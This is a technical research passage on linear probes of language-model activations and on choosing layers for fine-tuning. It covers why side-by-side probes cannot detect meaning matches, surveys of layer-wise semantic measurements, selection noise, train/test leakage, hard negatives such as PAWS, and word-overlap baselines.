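To classify all four pairs correctly, the probe would have to score both matches above some threshold t and both mismatches below it. The match scores would then add up to more than 2t and the mismatch scores to less than 2t, but the two sums are equal. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four right. The proof's only assumption about the model is that it processes the texts separately, so the result holds at every layer.

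The same argument applies to larger sets of reviews. Any two reviews produce four pairs, and the probe gets at least one of them wrong. Averaging over every choice of two reviews counts each match equally often and each mismatch equally often. A side-by-side probe therefore cannot exceed 75% accuracy on an equal mix of matches and mismatches if the mismatches include every wrong combination or a fair sample of them.

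In practice it will usually do much worse, because matches and mismatches have the same mean score. With N reviews, each text appears in one match and N − 1 mismatches, which is the same fraction of each group. Both groups therefore have a mean score of ū + v̄ + b, where ū and v̄ are the averages of u and v over all texts.

Ordinary training therefore fails. The usual logistic loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. When all weights are zero, the slope of the loss is proportional to the difference between the average input for matches and the average input for mismatches. That difference is zero by the same counting, so zero weights are already the best solution, and the probe gives every pair the same probability. A small or unevenly sampled training set will produce other weights, but they reflect the accidents of that sample.

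### A Gaussian example

Equal means still leave one possible clue, since the scores of matches and mismatches can differ in spread. Suppose that u and v both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In mismatches they are independent, so their sum has variance 2. In matches they are perfectly correlated, so the sum is 2u and has variance 4. If the probe calls every pair with a score above t a match, its accuracy on an equal mix is

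½[1 − Φ(t/2) + Φ(t/√2)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best threshold is the point where the two bell curves cross, which is at t² = 4 ln 2, or t ≈ 1.67. Above it lie about 20% of the matches, and below it 88% of the mismatches, so the accuracy is about 54%. Even this probe misses four fifths of the matches.

The 54% limit applies to adding the two halves, but the probe could also subtract them. With perfect correlation, u − v is exactly 0 for every match and has variance 2 for mismatches. A threshold just below 0 then classifies all the matches and half of the mismatches correctly, which gives the full 75%. This advantage shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens. The best threshold gives about 63% at a correlation of 0.9 and 54% at 0.5.

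Logistic training would find none of these solutions, for the reason above. AUC wouldn't reveal them either, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatch, which is exactly 0.5 in all these examples.

A side-by-side probe that reaches 90% on meaning match must therefore be using something other than the match, such as texts that appear mostly in one kind of pair. The proof doesn't apply to answer consistency, the label that Yang and colleagues predict from side-by-side vectors. Some questions get inconsistent answers under almost any wording, and a probe may be able to recognise them from one text alone.

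### What happens with real activations

In *SynCo*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) tested the side-by-side input on pairs of images. The task, from *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024), assigns colours to ten textures, and the goal is to tell whether the texture of one image goes with the colour of the other. Each property was easy to read from its own image's vector, but a linear probe on the two vectors side by side scored 50.00% in all five runs, the same as a probe that gives every pair the same answer. A linear probe scored 77.58% on the vector that the network produced from both images together.

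In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) compared all the main options for texts on the same sentence pairs. The pairs are hard because the two sentences in each share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing, like "the nurse trained the doctor" and "the doctor trained the nurse". Deng used the last token's vector and reported AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The figures below come from the layer where the joined input did best.

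| Model | Cosine | Differences and products | Side by side | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.541 | 0.950 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.483 | 0.941 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.508 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.897 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.513 | 0.756 |

The third and fourth columns look similar, but for different reasons. A linear probe on side-by-side vectors fails because it mathematically cannot detect a match. Differences and products could in principle detect one, so their poor results show that, in these models, the last-token vectors of separately read sentences don't record who trained whom in a form that a simple comparison can use.

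More training data separates the two problems. With 49,000 training pairs instead of about 1,200, a linear side-by-side probe still reached only 0.52 to 0.58. A small neural network on the same two vectors, which can multiply and compare entries, reached 0.72 to 0.75. A small transformer that read the separate vectors of every token in both sentences reached 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. The vectors therefore contained much of the information, but a linear formula couldn't use it.

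Results from an older experiment are consistent with this. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) trained the language model BERT to produce sentence vectors by attaching a classifier that sorted sentence pairs into three logical relations. They varied the classifier's input and measured how well the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors agreed with human similarity ratings, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The score was 66.04 with side-by-side vectors, 69.78 with absolute differences alone, 70.54 with products alone, and 78.37 with absolute differences and products together. The best input, side-by-side vectors plus absolute differences, scored 80.78.

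The proof would lead one to expect this result. Making the vectors of related sentences comparable can't help an additive classifier, so training doesn't directly push the model to do so. However, this isn't a probe experiment, since the training changed BERT itself, and the score doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy.

### What changes when the model reads both texts together

The proof does not apply to joined text because h can be any function of the two texts. When the model reads a plain summary after its abstract, attention can retrieve information from the corresponding passage in the abstract and the model can compare the two. If the residual stream encodes the result as a direction meaning roughly "these agree", a linear probe can detect it.

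A layer curve for joined text therefore partly shows where the model makes this comparison. In Deng's experiments, the joined probe peaked at layer 16 of 32 in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while probes on inputs built from separate vectors stayed near chance at every layer. Since those probes didn't improve at layer 16, the peak can't be where a single sentence's meaning becomes readable in general.

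A model that reads one text at a time, as Magical does during fine-tuning, does not need to make this comparison. Deng tried to predict the joined probe's scores from the same model's separate vectors, using linear fits on the vectors side by side, their products and differences, and their cosine similarity. The predictions' correlations with the actual scores were between −0.04 and 0.20.

Those sentence pairs were deliberately hard, however, and Magical's mismatches are probably much easier. Deng's small transformer reached 0.98 to 0.99 when it used separate token vectors from Qwen2.5-7B to tell a sentence's true partner from a random one. Separate vectors may contain plenty of usable information for pairs like these, and a probe on their differences and products could rank the layers sensibly. Such a probe would also be closer to what the contrastive loss acts on.

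Joining the texts also takes more computation, because the model has to run once for every pair instead of once for every text. Reimers and Gurevych calculate that comparing 10,000 sentences with one another takes about 50 million runs of BERT, or 65 hours on the hardware of the time, compared with about 5 seconds for separate vectors. The difference hardly matters for a few thousand probe pairs.

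### Last token or average

If the model processes the two texts in separate runs, a side-by-side probe's score is additive whether the probe uses the last token or an average over tokens. In both cases, each text's vector depends only on that text.

The choice of which tokens to average over matters more when the two texts are joined. Since no position receives information from later ones, only vectors from the second text onwards can reflect whether the texts match. If a 600-word abstract comes before a 200-word summary, about three quarters of the vectors in an average over all tokens carry no information about the match. Averaging over the summary alone excludes them.

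The last token has access to all the preceding text, but its vector may not contain all the evidence. The model also uses that vector to predict the next token, which might be just punctuation. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token probes with probes that average over tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B on single conversations rather than pairs of texts. Averaging worked better for detecting whether a conversation was about something high-stakes, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. It gave an AUC of up to 0.774 on new kinds of data, compared with at most 0.687 for the last token. For detecting whether a short reply flattered the user, the last token did best, at 0.879, and the averaged probes did worst. The word that revealed the flattery usually came at the end of those replies.

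A summary could contradict its abstract at any point, which is a reason to average over all the summary's tokens, with equal or trained weights, rather than use only the last one. If a probe does use the last token, ending every pair with the same short phrase keeps that token the same. The wording of the template still matters. Deng's AUC ranged from 0.919 to 0.950 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.716 to 0.863 for Llama 3 8B across four ways of joining the sentences, although the Llama test used fewer pairs and a layer away from the peak.

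### How high the best useless probe will score

Even with a good input, choosing the best of many layers favours lucky ones. Suppose that no layer contains any information about the label, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. With 100 test pairs, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 useless probes should therefore score about 60%. With 1,000 probes, roughly the number of components that Yang and colleagues rank on 100 test pairs, the highest lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best useless probe should score about 66%.

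The problem also affects probes that work. If all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 points and the best layer will probably score around 96%. On a chart, that layer would look clearly better than the rest, although all the layers are equally good.

These calculations make two independence assumptions. One is that the probes' errors are unrelated. But neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their probes tend to fail on the same pairs, and 32 layers give fewer than 32 independent chances of a high score by luck. The expected maximum for useless probes is therefore somewhat lower than 60%. Shared errors also make two layers easier to compare, because the difference between their scores depends only on the pairs where they disagree. If two layers each score about 90% on 100 pairs and disagree on six, the standard error of the difference is about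 2.4 points, compared with 4.2 if the scores were independent.

The other assumption, that the test pairs are independent, usually has the opposite effect and makes the estimated standard error too small. If one unusual abstract appears in five pairs, a probe may get all five wrong for the same reason. A hundred pairs made from 40 texts therefore contain less information than a hundred made from 200, and their true standard error is larger than 5 points.

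To avoid both assumptions, a researcher can shuffle the labels, retrain every probe and record the best score, then repeat this a few hundred times. If the texts recur, the shuffling should preserve that repetition, for example by changing which summary counts as the match for each abstract. The recorded scores give a direct estimate of how well the best layer does by chance.

Choosing the layer on one set of pairs and reporting its accuracy on another removes the inflation from the reported figure, but doesn't make the choice more reliable. Deng used separate sets to train the probes, choose settings and report results. The tabulated figures use the best layer on the third set, but choosing the layer on the second set instead gave the same layer for 26 of 30 models and changed the AUC by at most 0.011. Selection noise hardly matters for differences as large as those between joined and separate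 inputs, but it matters much more when choosing between layers 15 and 16.

A linear probe can score almost equally well at many layers. Bajwa and Poesio's probe for deception had a cross-validated AUC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest AUC. That's fine for someone who needs one good detector, but scores this close leave at least ten candidate layers for training and almost no basis for choosing the best of them.

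An interval for each layer's rank would make this visible. The researcher draws texts at random with replacement from the test set, recalculates every layer's accuracy on the pairs that belong to them, ranks the layers, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If a layer's rank ranges from 3rd to 24th, its place in the top 16 means little. This captures the uncertainty from the test texts but not from training the probe, so it is worth repeating the whole procedure with different random splits as well. (Twenty splits of the same collection are not twenty independent experiments, since they reuse the same texts.)

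### When a text appears in both splits

Researchers often build all their pairs first and then split them at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Suppose each abstract and each summary appears in one matched pair and one mismatched pair. For a typical test pair, the abstract's other pair has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and so does the summary's. About 96% of test pairs will then contain at least one text that also appears in training.

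Leakage can distort test accuracy because the probe can memorise individual texts. If some texts appear mostly in matches and others mostly in mismatches, the probe can learn which are which and do well on the test pairs without comparing the two texts in each pair. An additive score is enough for this. When each text appears in exactly one match and one mismatch, memorising lowers accuracy instead, because a text that the probe saw in a match turns up in the test set in a mismatch. A side-by-side probe can then fall below 50%.

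Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, found a severe case in a popular collection of question pairs from the website Quora. They predicted whether two questions were duplicates without reading them, using only how often each appeared in the collection and how many other questions had been paired with both. Their predictions were correct 79.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.6% for a neural network that read the questions. This was probably because Quora later added many non-duplicate pairs, using questions that appear only a few times.

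A model that takes the text as input can learn this bias too. Zhang and colleagues trained another network on the Quora pairs and tested it on pairs of identical questions. It assigned a lower probability of being duplicates to pairs whose question had appeared only once in the collection.

This may explain why side-by-side probes in Deng's work reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 on Quora pairs. Deng attributes the result to duplicates sharing a topic, but an additive score can't detect a shared topic because it can only use information from each question separately. Deng also built a version of the dataset in which every first question appears once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate. On that version, side-by-side probes fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, while joined probes still reached 0.80 to 0.83.

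Biologists have had the same problem predicting which molecules interact. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) scored each drug-protein pair only by the share of the protein's known pairs that were positive, ignoring the drug. This method did about as well as sophisticated models. When they balanced the test set so that each drug and each protein had about as many positive as negative pairs, its performance fell close to chance.

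In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) studied methods with typically reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. They made the training data biologically meaningless by scrambling the interactions while keeping each protein's number of interactions the same, yet test performance fell only slightly. When they made sure that no test protein closely resembled a training protein, performance was no better than chance.

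Most of this is easy to prevent with paired texts. The researcher first assigns each review to training or testing, keeping near-duplicates together, and then creates mismatched pairs within each split. Shuffling the summaries so that each abstract gets one wrong summary and each summary is used once balances the texts exactly.

Splitting pairs into training and test sets is harder when the same items recur in many combinations. *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes listing every protein in the test pairs, then training only on pairs that contain none of them. The prompts of Yang and colleagues reuse 24 wordings of each instruction, so applying this procedure to them would mean discarding every pair that mixes a training wording with a test wording. If that leaves too few pairs, the researcher can report accuracy separately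 for test pairs with two, one or no texts from the training set, a division that Bernett and colleagues credit to Park and Marcotte.

Leakage might change the ranking of layers instead of raising all the scores equally. Deng cites recent work that found that word identity is easiest to read from early layers and becomes harder to read with depth. A probe that succeeds by recognising particular texts could therefore score higher on early layers, while one that has to compare meanings would score higher on later ones.

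## Layer-by-layer measurements: where sameness of meaning can be read

Choosing layers with a probe makes sense only if information about meaning varies from layer to layer. Several groups have measured this variation by running texts through a frozen model and comparing its layers. They used paraphrases, translations, opposed statements or labelled single texts, and most did not fit a pair probe like Magical's. Depths below are mostly given as percentages because models have different numbers of layers, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%.

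These measurements show which layers the information can be read from, but not whether the model uses it there or whether those layers are good ones to fine-tune.

### Paraphrases against sentences that share words

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's activations follow meaning or wording. Each test item has three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor. In one item, the anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", and the paraphrase begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table". The distractor repeats the anchor but changes "open" to "closed", so it has nearly all the same words and a different meaning.

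The model reads the three texts separately. At each layer, the researchers scale the three vectors to length 1 and measure the distances between them. The layer succeeds on an item if

d(anchor, paraphrase) < min[d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)]

A layer would succeed a third of the time if the distances were in random order. A layer that registered only shared words would do worse, because the anchor and the distractor would nearly always be the closest pair. The test doesn't require training a classifier, and for vectors of length 1 it is equivalent to comparing cosine similarities, so it is close to what Magical's contrastive loss acts on.

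Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 items made from image captions and 125,000 made from short factual statements, in which the distractor usually names a different person or place. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests). They also tested two embedding models, trained specifically to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

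With vectors averaged over all tokens, the success rate often dipped around the middle of the model, then recovered and levelled off in the upper layers. Last-token vectors did worse on the factual statements, and their success rate stayed flat or rose slowly over the same middle layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they failed on many captions. The embedding models were nearly perfect on the factual statements but did poorly on captions that differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in a relation, such as who does what to whom.

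Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the model. In the second half, the tuned versions improved faster with depth than the untuned ones. This is a small hint about where training changes this property, although the experiment did not restrict training to particular layers.

Do the words fade as the meaning emerges? To find out, the researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify a token from its vector. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It became somewhat easier again later on, then harder near the end. At depths of about 40% to 60%, both word identity and meaning were hard to read. (The probe had to match each vector to the model's own input vectors for words, so it could have missed word identity stored in some other form.)

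The same dip appeared in most types of task on MTEB, a standard collection of tests for text vectors that includes retrieval, classification and similarity ratings. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, but not always in the last one. Scores for reranking, in which the vectors sort candidate texts by relevance, however, stayed about the same at every depth. Ranking layers by how well they handle word-sharing distractors would probably favour late layers over middle ones.

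### Translations

A sentence and its translation mean the same but share few words apart from names and numbers. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, took between 1,000 and 3,000 sentence pairs from novels for each of six languages paired with English. They ran them through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and calculated the information imbalance at each layer:

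Δ(X → Y) = 2r̄ / (N − 1)

Here X is the set of vectors for the English sentences, Y is the set for their translations, and N is the number of pairs. Each English sentence is paired with its nearest neighbour, the other English sentence with the closest vector. The rank is 1 if the neighbour's translation is the closest to the first sentence's translation, 2 if it is the next closest, and so on, and r̄ is the average rank. With 1,001 pairs and an average rank of 50, Δ is 0.10. A value near 0 means that sentences close together in English are also close together in translation, and a value near 1 means that distances in English give no information about distances in translation.

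This measure never compares an English vector directly with an Italian one. Δ would be low if the sentences had the same neighbours in both languages, even if all the Italian vectors lay far from the English ones. A contrastive loss based on cosine similarity would penalise that separation.

Δ was lowest in the middle layers for all six languages, though it stayed higher for Hungarian than for the others. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar curves, and the larger ones reached a lower minimum at a slightly earlier layer. When the researchers shuffled the translations, Δ was close to 1 at every layer, so the original result depended on correctly matched translations.

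The minimum was also broad. When Acevedo and colleagues compared a central layer of Llama 3 8B on English text with every layer of DeepSeek-V3 on the Hungarian translations, Δ stayed low from about 45% to 80% of DeepSeek-V3's depth. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that in other multilingual models, the correlation between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through and then declined. The four biomedical models of Gourisetty and colleagues fit this pattern too, as their representations of technical and plain abstracts converged in the middle-to-late layers.

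Averaging the last 20 tokens gave a much lower Δ than using the last one alone, but Δ was lowest in the central layers either way. Acevedo and colleagues had first removed the last two tokens of each sentence, because these were always punctuation and would have made the vectors look similar regardless of meaning.

Middle layers may do well on this test but badly on the distractors because they represent the general subject of a text well and its details poorly. In a sample of sentences from novels, hardly any two differ by only one word, so a rough idea of what each is about helps a lot. Telling a sentence from its distractors requires the details. This explanation is only a guess, since the two groups used different models for most of their tests.

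If the guess is right, it is a problem for Magical. Its mismatched pairs, each an abstract with the summary of another review, resemble the random sentences from novels, so a probe could score well at layers that represent only the topic. But the errors that matter in a medical summary, such as the false claim that the sweet solution does not reduce the pain, resemble the distractors.

### Single texts and opposed statements

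Other studies measure how well each layer represents the meaning of a single text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the final layer by 2% to 16% on average.

Skean and colleagues connect this with compression, arguing that the middle layers discard noise and keep what is useful. In models trained to predict the next token, the vectors within a text become less varied around the middle layers and then more varied again. The changes are much milder in BERT, which reads a text in both directions at once.

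Rizwan and colleagues found the same compression, but in their models performance was weak where compression was strongest and recovered only in later layers. The two groups agree that the final layer is often not the best one, but they disagree about the middle layers. They used different models and selections of tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

Where the vectors are read within a layer may explain some of the disagreement. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compares different places inside each layer of nine language models, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages and vectors averaged over tokens. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. In eight of the nine models, the best place was the normalised copy of the residual stream that the MLP receives as input.

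At 60% depth, probes on that copy beat probes on the final layer's stream by 2.4 percentage points on average. Probes on the ordinary stream at the same depth beat it by only 0.5. So moving the reading point within one layer gained about 1.9 points, nearly four times as much as moving it from the last layer to 60% depth. The normalised copy contains almost the same information as the stream beside it, and most of the gain probably comes from a form that suits the classifier better. (Yang and colleagues go to a finer level still and rank individual attention heads and MLPs.)

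*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the intrinsic dimension at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the vectors vary. The researchers studied five models with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, using the last token of 20-token passages. The intrinsic dimension was far below 4,096 at every layer, but it rose to a peak partway through. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase around this peak began at around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, so it seems to depend on real language.

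Small neural-network probes for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy, or close to it, during the same phase. Their tasks included detecting whether a sentence was semantically coherent and whether it described events in a plausible order. Linear probes for sentiment and toxicity behaved the same way. After the phase, accuracy usually stayed almost constant through the remaining layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model extracts the information once and then passes it on. They also propose using intrinsic dimension to choose layers for fine-tuning, but did not test this.

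In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how 11 models represent texts on six scientific topics. A linear boundary could separate the topics, and the separation became more pronounced in deeper layers. A probe trained on randomly mismatched texts may rely on differences in topic, which are much easier to detect than differences in meaning. If so, its accuracy could also rise with depth.

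Pairs of opposed statements remove this shortcut, because both statements have the same topic. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses pairs such as "Women excel in leadership roles" and "Women are not suited for leadership roles". The researchers give the model each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They train a linear probe without labels, rewarding it for giving the two versions confident probabilities that add up to 1. They then check whether the probe's scores separate the harmful statements from the safe ones.

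In the seven models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy was above 62.5% at about half of all layers and reached 75% at 28%. In smaller models, the shares were 19% and 1.6%. In a longer version of the paper, published in 2025, Sadiekh and colleagues also report that separation was strongest in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, and more even across layers in DeBERTa, which reads a text in both directions at once.

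In a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The separation collapsed in the models that predict the next token, which suggests it depended on the negation. However, the probe scores each statement individually for harmfulness. It shows where a model distinguishes opposite claims, which is related to detecting a match in meaning but easier, because it doesn't require comparing the two texts.

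### Where the peaks agree and where they move

The table lists these results roughly by depth, along with Deng's probe on joined sentences, which peaked at layer 16 of 32 in two models.

| Study | Texts | Measure | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Single texts | Probes for grammar and meaning | Level off between about 20% and 60% in most models, later in OPT |
| Skean and colleagues | Mixed benchmark | Average over 32 tasks | Often around 50% |
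| Deng | Word-sharing sentence pairs, joined | Linear probe | 50% in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | Opposed statements | Linear probe trained without labels | Middle layers in next-token models |
| *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* | Single texts | Linear classifier | About 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, 70% in Qwen3 |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Translations | Information imbalance | Central layers, with a broad minimum from about 45% to 80% in one comparison |
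| Saglam and colleagues | Six scientific topics | Linear separability | Deeper layers |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Paraphrases and distractors | Distances between vectors | Upper layers, after a dip at 40% to 60% |

None of these studies puts the best layer among the first few. This finding helps little in choosing layers, because it rules out only a small part of the model. Most of the studies also find that the last layer is no better than some earlier one. A natural explanation is that the last layers have to turn the earlier layers' output into a prediction of the next token.

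Results from two image models fit that explanation. Within each model, Acevedo and colleagues compared the representations of pictures showing the same kind of object. These matched best at about 42% depth in a model trained to predict an image piece by piece, and at the last layer in DINOv2, which is trained to produce useful final vectors.

Where the peak falls between the first and last layers depends on both the model and the task. Qwen3 and Llama 3 peak at different layers even on the same tasks. When Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to tell which sense of a word a text was using, performance dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. On most of their whole-sentence tests, the later layers did best.

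It also matters whether the model reads the two texts together or separately. Deng's pairs share most of their words, as do Rizwan and colleagues' anchors and distractors, but Deng's probe did best at 50% depth, in the middle of the range where the distance test did badly. The probe on joined texts detects the result of a comparison, while the distance test needs each text's vector to contain the relevant detail already. Two reasonable ways of measuring sensitivity to meaning could therefore select almost opposite sets of layers. Magical probably uses joined input for its probe and separate inputs for its loss.

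A researcher therefore can't apply a depth from this table to a new model. The safest approach is to measure the model that will be trained, on pairs that resemble the difficult cases in the real task, and to read the activations at the same place and in the same way as during training.

### Why a plateau makes the top K arbitrary

Suppose the researcher gets a curve like the one for translations, which stays near its best value from 45% to 80% depth. In a model with 32 layers, that covers layers 15 to 25, or 11 layers. If these are all equally good, a rule that keeps the best eight will leave out three chosen by chance.

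There are 165 ways to choose eight layers from 11. If the researcher repeated the measurement with new pairs, and the errors at different layers were independent, the two selections would have on average

8 × 8 / 11 ≈ 5.8

layers in common. Between two and three of the eight layers would change although nothing about the model had. A larger K creates a different problem. Keeping 16 layers would include the whole plateau plus five layers from outside it, where the curve is already worse.

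Longer plateaus make the choice of layers even more arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues' probes often stayed near their best accuracy through the last layer. If such a plateau began at layer 13, it would contain 20 layers, and even a top 16 would leave out four by chance. Two selections would then share about 13 layers. The classification results also suggest a flat curve, since accuracy on the ordinary stream at 60% depth and at the last layer differed by no more than 1.3 points in any of the nine models.

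More test pairs would reduce the noise but wouldn't necessarily make the ranking meaningful. With enough data, a difference of 0.2 points between layers 18 and 21 becomes statistically reliable, but it may still reflect something incidental, such as which token the probe reads or whether the vectors are normalised. In the module-by-module comparison, changing only the reading point produced differences about ten times as large.

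A fixed K also hides the problem, because the rule returns K layers however flat the curve is. An alternative is to keep every layer whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best layer's, using the standard error of the difference between the two. This would select a few layers when the curve has a sharp peak and most of the model when it is flat, so it would at least be obvious when the probe results don't strongly favor any layers.

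Later layers on a plateau in probe accuracy may score well only because the residual stream carries an earlier result forward, so their ranking is weak evidence of which layers computed the property. The start of the plateau is more informative because it marks the point by which earlier layers have made the property easy to read. But it doesn't identify a single responsible layer, because a property can build up gradually before a probe can detect it.

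An arbitrary choice of layer within the plateau matters more when only the selected layers have adapters, because adapters at the end of the plateau can't change the earlier layers that produced the representation. In Magical, every layer has an adapter, so a loss at layer 18 and a loss at layer 21 could have quite similar effects, and the probe's fine distinctions between layers would matter even less.

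## Checks on the probe: baselines, control tasks and harder pairs

Even a layer curve with one clear peak can mislead, because a probe may separate matching texts from mismatched ones without using their meaning. Some checks for this problem show only that a score is suspicious, while others can change which layers look best.

### Shared words as a shortcut

Suppose an abstract contains the sentence "Drawing blood from a vein causes less pain than pricking the heel". A researcher who makes mismatches at random might pair it with a sentence about plant genetics. Counting shared words is enough to label that pair correctly.

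To measure the overlap, one can count how often each word occurs in each sentence and take the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. The result is 1 if the sentences use the same words equally often and 0 if they have no words in common.

| Second sentence | Same meaning? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Taking blood from a vein hurts less than a heel prick | Yes | 0.64 |
| A gene from wild barley makes the crop resistant to mildew | No | 0.26 |
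| Drawing blood from a vein does not cause less pain than pricking the heel | No | 0.85 |
| Pricking the heel causes less pain than drawing blood from a vein | No | 1.00 |

Counting every score above 0.5 as a match classifies the paraphrase and the barley sentence correctly but gets the last two sentences wrong. No threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject those two, because both share more words with the original than the paraphrase does. They are hard negatives, since one negates the finding and the other swaps the two procedures. Random mismatches include hardly any pairs like these.

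### How PAWS makes hard pairs

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the best-known collection of hard pairs, with 108,463 pairs of sentences. A typical hard negative pairs "Flights from New York to Florida" with "Flights from Florida to New York". To make such pairs, Zhang and colleagues labelled each word by its type, such as place name or adjective, and had a program rearrange words of the same type. A language model picked the most natural-sounding result. They made most of the paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and they kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

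"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" tested classifiers trained on ordinary question pairs from Quora. The scores are from 2019, but this kind of test is still useful. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases was right on 83.2% of ordinary pairs but only 29.0% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. BERT fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so both did about as well as a program that calls every pair a paraphrase. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85.0%, but the simple classifier's only to 30.0%.

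PAWS also shows how hard negatives can introduce a new shortcut. Word swapping produced mostly non-paraphrases, while about 95% of the translated pairs were paraphrases, so a classifier might have learned to recognise translated text. The researchers therefore added pairs of a swapped sentence and a translation of the original, so that both groups contained translated sentences.

Hard negatives made from medical summaries would have the same problem. If every negative contains an added "not", the probe can classify the pairs by detecting that word alone. It would be better to make some negatives by removing a negation, and to edit the matching summaries too without changing their meaning, so that signs of editing don't reveal the label. People also need to check the negatives, because some swaps don't change the meaning ("A and B reduced pain" means the same as "B and A reduced pain").

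### Baselines that use less than the model

A word-overlap classifier shows how much of the task requires no language model. Recent papers usually report a version for single texts called TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to common ones. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. TF-IDF reached 54.6%, the model's embedding layer reached 54.5%, and guessing would give 10.0%. The words alone therefore account for more than four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

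The size of this effect depends on the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic texts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98. It did worse on sentiment, at 0.83 compared with 0.97 for activations, because phrases like "not bad" mean the opposite of what their words suggest. TF-IDF reached 73% on the six difficulty levels in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, where guessing gives 16.7%. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires the probe to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points on its hardest pairs.

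A standard TF-IDF baseline would be misleading for pairs. If the researcher joins the two texts and counts words, the classifier adds up a separate term for each text, so the proof about side-by-side probes applies to it too. It would score about 50% on balanced pairs, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the words don't reveal the answer. The baseline needs the overlap between the texts as an input, for instance the similarity from the table above, along with the number of shared numerals and drug names.

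The embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before attention has combined any of them, has the same problem. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3 8B in which probing this layer was expected to fail, because a single final token can't express a concept such as ambition. But probing worked when the embeddings of all tokens were averaged, which is much like using a bag of words. For a joined pair, though, the average is again almost a sum of two separate parts, one from each text. A fair baseline averages each text's embeddings separately and gives the probe the differences and products of the two averages. It rules out a slightly subtler shortcut than exact word overlap, which is matching related words such as "pain" and "hurts", whose embeddings are probably similar.

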